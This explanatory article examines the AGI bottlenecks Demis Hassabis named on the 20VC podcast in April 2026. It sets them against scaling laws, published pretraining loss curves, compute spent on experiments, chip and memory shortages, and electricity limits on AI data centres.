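# The bottlenecks to AGI that Demis Hassabis named on the 20VC podcast in April 2026

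## What Hassabis said and the terms needed to follow it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI system that could do everything the human mind can do, whereas existing systems do some things well and others badly. Google DeepMind is one of several companies trying to build AGI. Demis Hassabis co-founded it in London in 2010 as a start-up called DeepMind. He trained as a neuroscientist and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He was CEO of Google DeepMind when Harry Stebbings interviewed him for 20VC, a podcast about venture capital. 20VC published the episode, *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on Why AGI is Bigger than the Industrial Revolution*, on 7 April 2026. In August 2026 Hassabis handed the daily running of the laboratory to Koray Kavukcuoglu and became its chair, as well as chief scientist of Alphabet,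 Google's parent company. He and Pichai announced the change to staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

About three minutes into the episode, Stebbings asked what the biggest bottlenecks were. A bottleneck here is a missing resource or ability that holds back progress toward AGI even if everything else improves.

### The question and the answer

When asked about the bottlenecks to AGI, Hassabis named only compute, the processing capacity that developers use to train, test and run AI models. He called it "the big one", according to *Demis Hassabis*, an unofficial full transcript, and gave two reasons. Larger models trained with more compute have kept proving more capable, a pattern that researchers describe with fitted formulas called scaling laws. Researchers also need compute to experiment, because an idea that works in a small test may fail in the main system.

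Hassabis named the other bottlenecks over the next ten minutes, in answers to different questions. Unlike compute, which is a resource, these are abilities. Stebbings asked where the field had fallen behind expectations. Hassabis thought it was mostly ahead, but said some big things were missing, "like continual learning". Continual learning means acquiring lasting knowledge after training is over, which current models do not do. Stebbings then asked whether that was the breakthrough he was most excited by, and Hassabis added new memory systems and long-term and hierarchical planning. In hierarchical planning, a system sets coarse goals first and fills in the steps later. He also named consistency, "maybe one of the biggest" of the remaining problems. He called current systems "jagged intelligences" because they can excel at a question worded one way and fail at something elementary when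 the wording changes.

Hassabis was much more tentative about world models, which predict how an environment will change, usually in response to an action. Stebbings had asked about a future beyond large language models and brought up Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who regards language models as a dead end. Hassabis disagreed with LeCun, said the odds were roughly even that something was still missing, and gave world models as an example of what that might "perhaps" be.

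Compute is the only item Hassabis gave when asked for a bottleneck. The missing abilities can fairly be called bottlenecks too, since he has said elsewhere that AGI will require them. But people tend to read a ranking into the interview, with compute first and the rest following in order, and that ranking comes partly from the order in which Stebbings asked his questions.

Hassabis did not describe a shortage of power as an obstacle between current systems and AGI. Energy came up in a separate question, when Stebbings asked how the world could meet AI's energy needs. Video Highlight's *Demis Hassabis*, a machine summary of the video, puts the bottleneck question at 02:58 and the energy question at 24:06. Hassabis argued that AI would more than make up for the energy it uses in the medium to long run, partly by making national grids 30–40% more efficient.

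The transcript is reliable on the points that matter. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, an independent news report on the episode, lists the same four missing abilities and includes the same remark about jaggedness, except for a filler word. The report does not cover Hassabis's answer about compute, but Video Highlight's summary matches the transcript on that point.

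### How a model is built and used

A foundation model is a large neural network that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots such as Google's Gemini, are one type. The network is essentially a very long calculation, and its weights are the numbers in it that training adjusts. Hassabis calls them "parameters", which means the same thing here. The input arrives as tokens, which for text are words or fragments of words. Images, sound and video can also become tokens.

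The first and longest stage is pretraining. The network reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training software then compares this guess with the token that really came next and computes an error, or loss:

$$L = -\ln p$$

where $p$ is the probability that the network gave to the correct token. If it gave the correct token a probability of one half, the loss is about 0.7; if it gave one in a hundred, the loss is about 4.6. The software works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight $w$, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces it:

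$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. In practice the software averages over many tokens before each step and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The largest training runs probably passed $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, Inside Privacy's summary of an international scientific assessment.

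Later stages rely heavily on reinforcement learning. The system tries something and receives a score, rather than copying a correct next token, and training shifts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In a talk to a Stanford audience that McDowell (2026) published, Hassabis described one of DeepMind's first programs, which had to learn the video game Pong from the roughly 20,000 pixels on the screen, with no separate information about where the ball was. It could not win a point for what felt like six months, though he said it may have been two. Then it won one, then several, then whole games. The neural network found the patterns in the pixels, and reinforcement learning on top of it chose the moves. In chatbots, the score often comes from people who judge the answers. Developers also use reinforcement learning to produce "reasoning" models, which work through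 a problem at length and compare possible results before answering.

After all this, developers normally fix the weights and release the model. Every user gets the same weights, and nothing a user types changes them. Information specific to the current task has to fit in the model's context window, which is the text, images or video it can process at one time. In a talk at the start-up investor Y Combinator, Hassabis compared the window to human working memory (StationLM's unofficial transcript, *How to Build the Future*, 2026). People can hold about seven digits in mind, while a model can hold a million tokens or more. By his estimate, a million tokens covers only about 20 minutes of raw live video.

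Continual learning and memory are therefore different problems, although they overlap. Continual learning concerns the model's weights, which do not change after training ends. Memory concerns what information to keep outside the weights, where to keep it, and how to find it when it is needed. If someone tells a chatbot about a new job today, it may "remember" next week, but usually because software around the model saved a note and put it back into the context window.

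An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The model picks an action, software carries it out, the result goes into the context window, and the model picks again. Benjamin Larsen, who works on AI safety at the World Economic Forum, gave the example of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that users can give access to their email and calendar. Planning starts to matter with agents, since a chatbot only has to get through one reply at a time. The lack of continual learning is also a bigger problem for agents. Hassabis told the Y Combinator audience that agents cannot yet take over whole tasks partly because they adapt poorly to the specific setting where people use them.

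### What would count as AGI, and when

On 20VC, Hassabis defined AGI as a system that exhibits "all the cognitive capabilities the human mind has". He uses the human mind as the standard because the brain is the only known proof that general intelligence is possible.

The word "all" makes this a very demanding definition. In an interview at Davos in January 2026, published as *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Hassabis said that an AGI would have to be able to arrive at a theory like general relativity or found a new genre of art as Picasso did. He also included the kind of physical skill that athletes have. Solving a problem someone else posed would not be enough, even one as hard as protein folding. Kantrowitz objected that most people would call such a system superintelligent. Hassabis disagreed, arguing that these abilities belong to human-level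 intelligence because individual humans have shown them, and that superintelligence should mean feats beyond any human brain, such as thinking in 14 dimensions.

Other people in the field set the bar lower. Larsen leads an expert council whose working definition requires only human-like cognitive performance across a range of digital settings, and he thought some systems already met it to some extent. Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, distinguishes minimal AGI from full AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, and Legg gives it a 50% chance by 2028. Full AGI, which he expects three to six years after that, is also capable of exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. Hassabis means something close to Legg's full AGI. The difference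 affects any list of bottlenecks, because a system could meet the lower bar without ever inventing a theory.

Hassabis told Stebbings that there was "a very good chance" of AGI within five years, but he gave no percentage. At Davos, right after giving the demanding definition that mentions athletes, he had said five to ten years. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that later in 2026 he had shortened his estimate to two or three years.

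He also told Stebbings that his expectations had barely changed since 2010. He recalled that Legg used to write blog posts extrapolating the growth of compute and the progress of algorithms, and that the founders expected AGI to take about twenty years. "I think we're pretty much on track", he said. In one of those posts, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, written at the end of 2009 and still online, Legg gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI and 2028 as the average of his probability distribution, with a 90% chance that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. Those dates were about fifteen and eighteen years away, not twenty, but Hassabis's recollection is broadly right.

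Legg plotted the speed of the world's fastest supercomputers over fifty years and expected the trend to reach $10^{18}$ operations per second by 2020 and $10^{20}$ before 2030. He concluded that computer power would probably no longer decide whether AGI was possible, and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. More compute would still help people search for them. Hassabis made a similar point to Stebbings sixteen years later when he said that ideas need to be tested at scale, but he put compute at the top of his list of bottlenecks, while Legg had treated it as secondary.

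None of this confirms the forecast. Carl Shulman asked under the post how Legg could be 90% sure of an eighteen-year window when equally well-informed people disagreed. Legg answered that the few people he had asked gave similar estimates, and admitted they were quite likely a biased sample. Being "on track" in 2026 means Hassabis's current forecast matches the founders' old one.

### His list on other occasions

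Hassabis is asked what AGI still needs in nearly every interview, and his answers vary. In a January 2025 conversation published as *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* (Kantrowitz, 2025), he named reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory, and added consistency and the ability to invent scientific hypotheses. The table compares that list with the ones he gave at Davos, on 20VC and in the Y Combinator talk, which came out on 29 April 2026. A dash means he did not list the item.

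| | January 2025 | Davos, January 2026 | 20VC, 7 April 2026 | Y Combinator, 29 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | – | – | "the big one" | – |
| Continual learning | – | yes | yes | yes |
| Memory | long-term memory | better memory, more efficient context windows | new memory systems | some aspects of memory |
| Planning | hierarchical | long-term | long-term and hierarchical | – |
| Reasoning | yes | long-term | – | long-term |
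| Consistency | yes | – | "maybe one of the biggest" | yes |
| World models | – | "essential", elsewhere in the interview | possible gap | – |
| Scientific creativity | yes | part of his definition of AGI | – | later in the talk |

Memory is on all four lists. So is long-term thinking, if "long-term reasoning" in the Y Combinator talk covers what Hassabis elsewhere calls planning, which seems likely. Continual learning is not on the January 2025 list, but it comes first among the missing abilities on all three 2026 lists. Reasoning came first on the 2025 list without any qualifier, but by 2026 only long-term reasoning remained. Reasoning models had become common by then, so perhaps he saw short-term reasoning as a less urgent problem.

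Hassabis's position on world models was among those that changed most. At Davos, he called them essential because a system needs some grasp of how the world works to plan in it over long periods. Less than three months later, on 20VC, he qualified their inclusion with "perhaps".

Hassabis did not discuss scientific creativity on 20VC, but he was still interested in it. Stebbings never asked about it, and when they talked about science, they discussed drug discovery and clinical trials. On a World Economic Forum panel in January, Hassabis had said that coming up with the right question or theory was much harder than solving an existing problem, and that one or two ingredients for it might be missing. Three weeks after 20VC, at Y Combinator, he proposed what he calls the Einstein test, which involves training a system only on what people knew in 1901 and then seeing whether it can produce what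 Einstein published in 1905.

Compute appears only on the 20VC list, probably because Stebbings asked about bottlenecks, while Kantrowitz and the Y Combinator host, Garry Tan, asked what it would take to reach AGI or what was missing. Hassabis still brought up compute later in the Y Combinator talk, saying that nobody has enough to spare to build two different frontier models at maximum size. He expected the physical manufacture of chips to remain a bottleneck for at least the next few decades, even if energy became almost free.

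## Compute for larger models and for experiments

Hassabis gave Stebbings two reasons for needing more compute, training larger models and running experiments. Training a larger model takes one long run, with tens of thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. Experiments are many shorter runs, most of which never become part of a product. There is much better public evidence on the large runs, because scaling laws describe them and two companies have published data on them, but experiments probably use more of the compute.

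### What a larger model gains

Training loss falls predictably as developers increase a model's size, data or compute, as Weng explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (2026). The relationship is close to a straight line on a log-log graph. Weng sees these scaling laws mainly as a way to decide how to divide limited compute between a larger model and more data.

The best-known scaling law dates from 2022, when Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted this formula to the results:

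$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the loss that an infinitely large model trained on unlimited data would still have, since nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The term with $N$ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the term with $D$ is the extra loss from limited training text.

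The team then trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens. For those numbers the formula gives

$$L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94$$

DeepMind's previous large model, Gopher, had four times as many weights as Chinchilla but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, so its training took about the same compute. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99, and Chinchilla did beat it on most benchmarks. DeepMind got this improvement from a better idea about how to use compute, without using more of it. By the same formula, a model with Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to weights could match Gopher's loss with less than a third of Gopher's compute.

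Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so training Chinchilla took roughly $6ND = 5.9 \times 10^{23}$ operations. With ten times the compute and the same ratio of tokens to weights, both the weights and the tokens would increase by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2.

| Compute | Operations | Weights | Tokens | Predicted loss | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
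| Chinchilla | $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | – |
| 10 times | $5.9 \times 10^{24}$ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.865 | 0.072 |
| 100 times | $5.9 \times 10^{25}$ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.814 | 0.051 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 29% of the remaining loss above 1.69. The gains never stop, but each is smaller than the last and takes ten times as much compute. Hassabis described roughly this pattern when Stebbings asked him whether scaling had reached a plateau. He said that early language models had almost doubled in performance with each generation, and that this had to slow down at some point. He called the returns "still very substantial", though somewhat smaller than at the start, according to *Demis Hassabis*.

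The formula predicts loss, but nobody has a reliable way to convert loss into abilities. The fall from 1.94 to 1.81 means that the model's typical probability for the correct token rises from 14.4% to 16.3%. A difference this small can separate a model that fails at a task from one that can do it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

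The formula also assumes that developers keep using the same kind of network, training method and data. Better ones lower the whole curve. The table therefore shows diminishing returns to compute alone, and progress over time can look quite different.

### The fall in loss since early 2026

Frontier companies rarely publish their loss figures, because these clearly show competitors how advanced a company's models are. OpenAI published its figures anyway on 22 November 2026. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI techniques just use the intelligence that comes from training a system to compress a huge body of data. Compression is equivalent to prediction here, since a text takes less space to store when a model can predict most of it. He therefore wants companies to compare models by their loss and to use it in shared safety standards.

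OpenAI measured its pretrained models' loss on a fixed set of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the results for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, and two straight lines fit them well. From 2022 to early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After a break in February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model.

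Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 had barely lower loss than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was the exception. So Stebbings's question about a plateau was reasonable, at least for pretraining at OpenAI. The company's models still became far more useful in those years, mostly through the later stages of training. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

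Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the new data as confirmation of what he had been saying for a year, that pretraining was still improving but had become boring compared with reinforcement learning. He also wished for the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis. OpenAI plotted loss against dates instead, so although the graph shows that models got better at prediction much faster in 2026, it does not show how much of the improvement came from each additional unit of compute.

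More compute alone is an unlikely explanation. According to the 2022 formula, lowering Chinchilla's loss by 0.156 would take about 800 times its compute. The comparison is loose because OpenAI measured loss on code and the formula's constants differ between datasets. But under any law of this shape, the curve should gradually flatten if compute grows steadily, and OpenAI's curve became steeper. Either compute grew much faster than before or the training recipe improved, and quite possibly both.

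*gw's Shortform* (2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, offers a fairly mundane account of how both could have happened at once. It argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research bearing fruit at the same time. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated ideas and then used chips it already had. The sharp fall would then be partly a one-time catch-up, and nobody should expect it to continue at the same rate.

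Anthropic's loss also fell sharply late in the year. Its chief science officer, Kaplan, published the company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in reply to Pachocki. The curve runs from its first Claude model in 2023 to three internal models from August, September and November 2026. The November model had much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model, on a combined measure of capability, according to 机器之心's Chinese-language report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). OpenAI's particular troubles cannot explain Anthropic's result. Still, it is a single model, and each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, as Faisal notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026).

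Mowshowitz also questions the measurements for the older models, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so changing the tokenizer can alter the loss per token even if the model is no better or worse. He reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the whole graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

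It is also puzzling that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, stayed on trend while OpenAI's loss departed from its own. On 5 December, researchers at METR proposed that this happened because models differ in how well they use multiple output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss measures the prediction of one token at a time, whereas a benchmark answer may depend on thousands of tokens of reasoning. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that was reviewed less than its usual reports.

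The new data therefore support Hassabis's claim that pretraining still brings gains, but do not test his claim that the returns to compute have shrunk.

### Experiments at a realistic scale

Hassabis's second reason for needing compute was that an idea which works in a small test may fail in the main system. "The cloud is our workbench", he told Stebbings. A laboratory with many researchers and many ideas needs a lot of compute to test them properly.

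Some simple algebra shows why a small test can mislead. Suppose that with the current method the loss above its floor falls as $aC^{-\alpha}$, where $C$ is compute, and that with a new method it falls as $bC^{-\beta}$. To match the new method, the old one would need more compute by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\alpha} C^{\,\beta/\alpha - 1}$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, $C$ drops out and a test that uses little compute gives the right answer for every scale. Otherwise, the new method's advantage grows with compute if $\beta$ is larger and shrinks if $\beta$ is smaller. In the latter case, which Hassabis warned about, the advantage may become a disadvantage.

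Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. In it, mixture of experts, a design in which only some parts of a network run for each token, makes training 1.1 times as efficient at $10^{20}$ operations and 4 times as efficient at $10^{25}$. In the formula above, this requires $\beta$ to be only about 11% larger than $\alpha$. A researcher who ran only the small test might dismiss the idea, although it would save three quarters of the compute at the larger scale.

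Something like this seems to have happened on a large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They tested important innovations in small models, and these explained less than a tenfold gain. Using other published work, they estimated that untested innovations added less than another tenfold. Most of the 22,000-fold gain remained unexplained.

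They then compared two network designs across a range of scales: the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token after another, and the transformer, which underlies today's language models. The transformer's loss fell faster as compute grew, so its advantage widened with scale. By extrapolating this trend to large models, the team could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers. The result depends heavily on that extrapolation, but it fits Hassabis's point well, because a laboratory confined to small experiments would have badly underestimated the value of the switch.

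A different experiment found that efficiency gains came mainly from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published model recipe and a public body of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, while better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because loss is not comparable between models trained on different data. Their largest runs used $10^{19}$ operations, a ten-millionth of $10^{26}$. If the gains from better network design grow with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer, this experiment would understate how much those gains contribute at the frontier.

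The amount of compute a company uses also affects how much algorithmic progress it measures. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a company trains a model with $10^{25}$ operations in 2025 and a better one with $3 \times 10^{25}$ in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken $10^{26}$ operations, so the company concludes that its algorithms have become about three times as efficient. If it had tested the new algorithms with only the 2025 amount of compute, it would have measured a 2.5-fold gain. The rest of the gain depended on having more compute. Davidson thinks this effect is small as long as companies measure progress every few months. If he is right, algorithmic progress would slow somewhat if compute stopped growing, but would not collapse.

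Realistic tests take a lot of compute. A test at $10^{24}$ operations uses 1% of the compute of a $10^{26}$ run, so a hundred such tests use as much compute as training the final model. Each idea also needs tests at several sizes to show whether its advantage grows or shrinks with scale.

The best public estimate of how a laboratory divides its compute comes from the research group Epoch AI, in *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025). It estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion that year on compute for research and development, and about $2 billion on running models for users. Only a minority of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, other research and unreleased models. These are outside estimates for one company in one year, but they suggest that laboratories use more compute on developing models than on the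 final training runs of the ones they release.

### Why smaller training runs still leave compute scarce

Kaplan wrote in his article that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, and that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under $10^{26}$ operations. Some of those models advanced the frontier. Yet he also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Kaplan led one of the first major studies of scaling laws, in 2020, so he is unlikely to overlook the value of large training runs.

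Outsiders had typically assumed that Anthropic used more than $10^{26}$ operations to train its models. Sam McCandlish, another of the company's founders, said that some had needed considerably less, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov stressed that the claim covers only "most" models, so the largest, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded $10^{26}$. McCandlish also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although it cannot see their data. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how much compute Google or OpenAI uses.

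Kaplan's statements are compatible because a final training run takes up only a small part of a laboratory's chip time. For example, 100,000 chips that each sustain $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, a realistic rate for the standard chips of 2024, would complete $10^{26}$ operations in about 29 days. A company that trained three models a year, each with that many operations, would use the chips for less than a quarter of the time. It could spend the remaining nine months on the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

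Even a finding that saves compute can take many experiments to establish. DeepMind trained more than 400 models in its Chinchilla research to show that Gopher was too large for its training data.

Better algorithms do not make chips less valuable. If a new method makes training three times as efficient, every chip can do three times as much useful work. A laboratory could then train the same model more cheaply, but if it is competing with others, it is more likely to train a better one. So algorithms can account for most of the growth in capabilities while compute remains the resource researchers most want more of.

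This makes Hassabis's second reason look stronger than his first by the end of 2026. If developers can reach the frontier with runs below $10^{26}$ operations, the size of the largest possible run probably isn't the main constraint for most of them. The number of ideas they can test properly is a more likely one. Hassabis told Stebbings that it was getting harder to get the same gains from the same ideas, and that laboratories able to invent new algorithms would pull ahead. McCandlish expects progress to speed up further as AI systems take over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much. But those systems would also need compute for their experiments.

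### Chips and memory

A laboratory with enough money can still fail to get the compute it wants, because manufacturers cannot make enough of the parts. In a January 2026 interview for *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026), Hassabis said memory chips were the part in shortest supply, but that it would "probably be something else tomorrow".

AI processors depend on high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked in layers and mounted beside the processor so that data can move between them very quickly. A language model needs this speed because the processor must read the model's weights again for every token it produces. At two bytes per weight, a model the size of Chinchilla takes up 140 billion bytes. Nvidia's H200 chip can read 4.8 trillion bytes a second, so one pass through the weights takes about 29 milliseconds. This limits a single user to about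 34 tokens a second, however fast the processor does arithmetic. Operators make better use of each pass by answering many users at once, but every conversation also needs its own space in the same memory. Without enough high-bandwidth memory, more processors are of little use.

Users compete with researchers for these chips. Hassabis told Albergotti that AI had entered an era of full commercialisation, in which a company has to "balance serving with training". Google had just agreed to supply AI to Apple and had built it into Gmail, and both add to the requests its data centres must handle. More customers can therefore leave less compute for research on the next model, although they also bring in money for more chips.

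Commercial pressure also leads companies to withhold research they would once have published, which Hassabis regretted. People at other leading laboratories told Albergotti that this hardly matters because staff change jobs so often that ideas spread anyway. But where secrecy works, laboratories have to use compute to repeat experiments that another has already run.

Google has dealt with scarcity partly by pooling compute from around the company. Hassabis told Stebbings that DeepMind's recent progress owed much to this pooling, which let it build the biggest models instead of two or three competing versions. Google can make this gain only once, however. Chips also need electricity, and supplying the amounts that new data centres require takes years.

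## Electricity for AI data centres

When Stebbings asked about AI's "unprecedented" need for energy, Hassabis answered that AI would eventually "more than pay for itself in terms of energy costs", according to *Demis Hassabis*. He was counting on more efficient grids and on technologies that AI would help to invent: fusion, better batteries, and superconductors, which carry current without resistance.

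That forecast is about whether AI will eventually save more energy than it uses, not whether a lack of power is slowing AI down today. Even if AI could save a great deal of energy in 2040, a company that has to wait until 2030 for a grid connection would still be held back now.

### The energy for one training run

A single training run uses less electricity than the size of new data centres might suggest. The energy is

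$$E = \frac{C}{r}\,P$$

where $C$ is the number of operations in the run, $r$ is the number of useful operations each chip completes per second, and $P$ is the power each chip draws, including its share of cooling and networking. For a run of $10^{26}$ operations on the standard chips of 2024, $r$ is about $4 \times 10^{14}$ and $P$ about 1.4 kilowatts. The run then takes 69 million chip-hours and 97 gigawatt-hours (GWh). Spread over 100 days, this is a steady 40 megawatts.

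Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do more work per unit of energy. At 40% of its peak speed, each chip completes about $10^{15}$ useful operations per second and draws roughly 2 kilowatts.

| Run of $10^{26}$ operations in 100 days | Chips of 2024 | Blackwell chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chips needed | 29,000 | 12,000 |
| Energy | 97 GWh | 56 GWh |
| Steady power | 40 megawatts | 23 megawatts |

The data centre that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abilene, Texas, will draw up to 1.2 gigawatts, as much as 313,000 typical American family homes at peak load, according to Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*. At that rate it would use 97 GWh in about three and a half days. With Blackwell chips, it could power about 50 of these training runs at once, or one run 50 times as large.

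Companies need sites this big to power all their chips, most of which are serving users or running experiments at any given time. Power would limit training itself only if runs became much larger. A run of $10^{28}$ operations on Blackwell chips would need 2.3 gigawatts for 100 days, nearly twice the capacity of the Abilene site.

### How much electricity data centres use

Data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to *Energy demand from AI* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which collects energy statistics and advises governments. A terawatt-hour is a thousand gigawatt-hours. In 2025 consumption rose 17% to 485 TWh, and AI-focused data centres used 50% more than the year before, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The training run on 2024 chips would use 0.02% of the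 2025 total.

The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year. But generating video, reasoning at length or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query, and people are using AI more for these tasks.

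In April 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) expected data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of world electricity. Its *World Energy Outlook*, published on 19 November, raised the estimate to roughly 1,000 TWh, assuming governments carry out their stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

These amounts are modest on a global scale. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate through 2027* (2026) forecasts that the world's total electricity consumption will grow by 2,100 TWh between 2025 and 2027. That is more than four times what all data centres used in 2025.

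Data centres make up much more of the growth in electricity demand in the United States. The IEA attributes around half of the growth in US demand through 2030 to them, according to PV Tech's *Electricity demand to grow rapidly in ‘new era’ for energy, says IEA*. The US Energy Information Administration expects national consumption to rise 2.2% in 2026 and 1.6% in 2027, according to Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026).

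The load is also very concentrated. Fewer than 100 large AI projects would together need 50 gigawatts, roughly Britain's peak demand, according to *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026), 金融界's Chinese-language report on the *Outlook*. In some of the main growth markets, planned projects would need more power than the whole area now uses at its peak. Developers will not build all of them, but grid operators can't easily tell which will go ahead.

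### Waiting for power

Gillett argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centres and that the difficulty is getting it to them. *Why some data centers wait years for electricity* (Mercer, 2026) reports that a company can build a data centre in one to three years, while the grid infrastructure to power it may take five to fifteen. The IEA's 2025 report *Energy and AI* estimated that a new transmission line takes four to eight years to build in advanced economies, and found that waits for transformers and cables had doubled in three years.

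Generating capacity is also becoming scarce in some places. PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states, including Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres. It holds auctions in which suppliers commit years ahead to making power capacity available. The auction for 2028/2029 fell 6.8 gigawatts short of what PJM needs for reliable supply, according to EconoTimes' *EIA Sees U.S. Electric-Power-Sector Generation Near 4,390 Billion Kilowatthours* (2026). The shortfall is more than five times Abilene's peak load.

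Delay matters to AI companies much more than the price of electricity. At eight cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly what American industry pays, the 97 GWh for that training run would cost less than $8 million. Its 29,000 chips would cost nearly $900 million at $30,000 each, although the company can reuse them. Paying well above the usual price for power therefore makes sense if it arrives a year sooner.

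Many developers are trying to do this by generating their own power on site, mostly from natural gas. How common this will become is disputed. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, forecasts that on-site power will supply well over half of new US data centres from 2028. According to the analysis, the shortage of large gas turbines proved far easier to get around than many had feared, because other manufacturers supplied engines and fuel cells.

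The IEA isn't convinced that on-site generation will be faster at scale. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, and a data centre without a grid connection needs 30–70% more generating capacity than its demand, to cover breakdowns and sudden changes in load. In satellite images, only about a fifth of the planned US projects had started clearing land or building. The IEA expects 15–27 gigawatts of on-site gas power at data centres by 2030, whereas SemiAnalysis says on-site power could exceed 40 gigawatts by 2028.

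Data centre projects also face shortages of skilled labour and opposition from local residents, according to *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026). Extra power is of little use to a company that can't get chips, and the IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last at least until the end of 2027.

The evidence suggests that power limits how quickly companies can add compute, particularly in the United States, but that they can still add a lot. The IEA says bottlenecks have made its faster growth scenarios for the next few years less likely. But according to 金融界, it also found from satellite tracking of 93 large AI sites that data centre capacity had grown tenfold in two years. Electricity is therefore part of the compute bottleneck Hassabis named, though he didn't mention it in that answer.

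### Could grids be 30–40% more efficient?

Hassabis did not explain to Stebbings what he meant by the efficiency of a grid, or where his figure of 30–40% came from.

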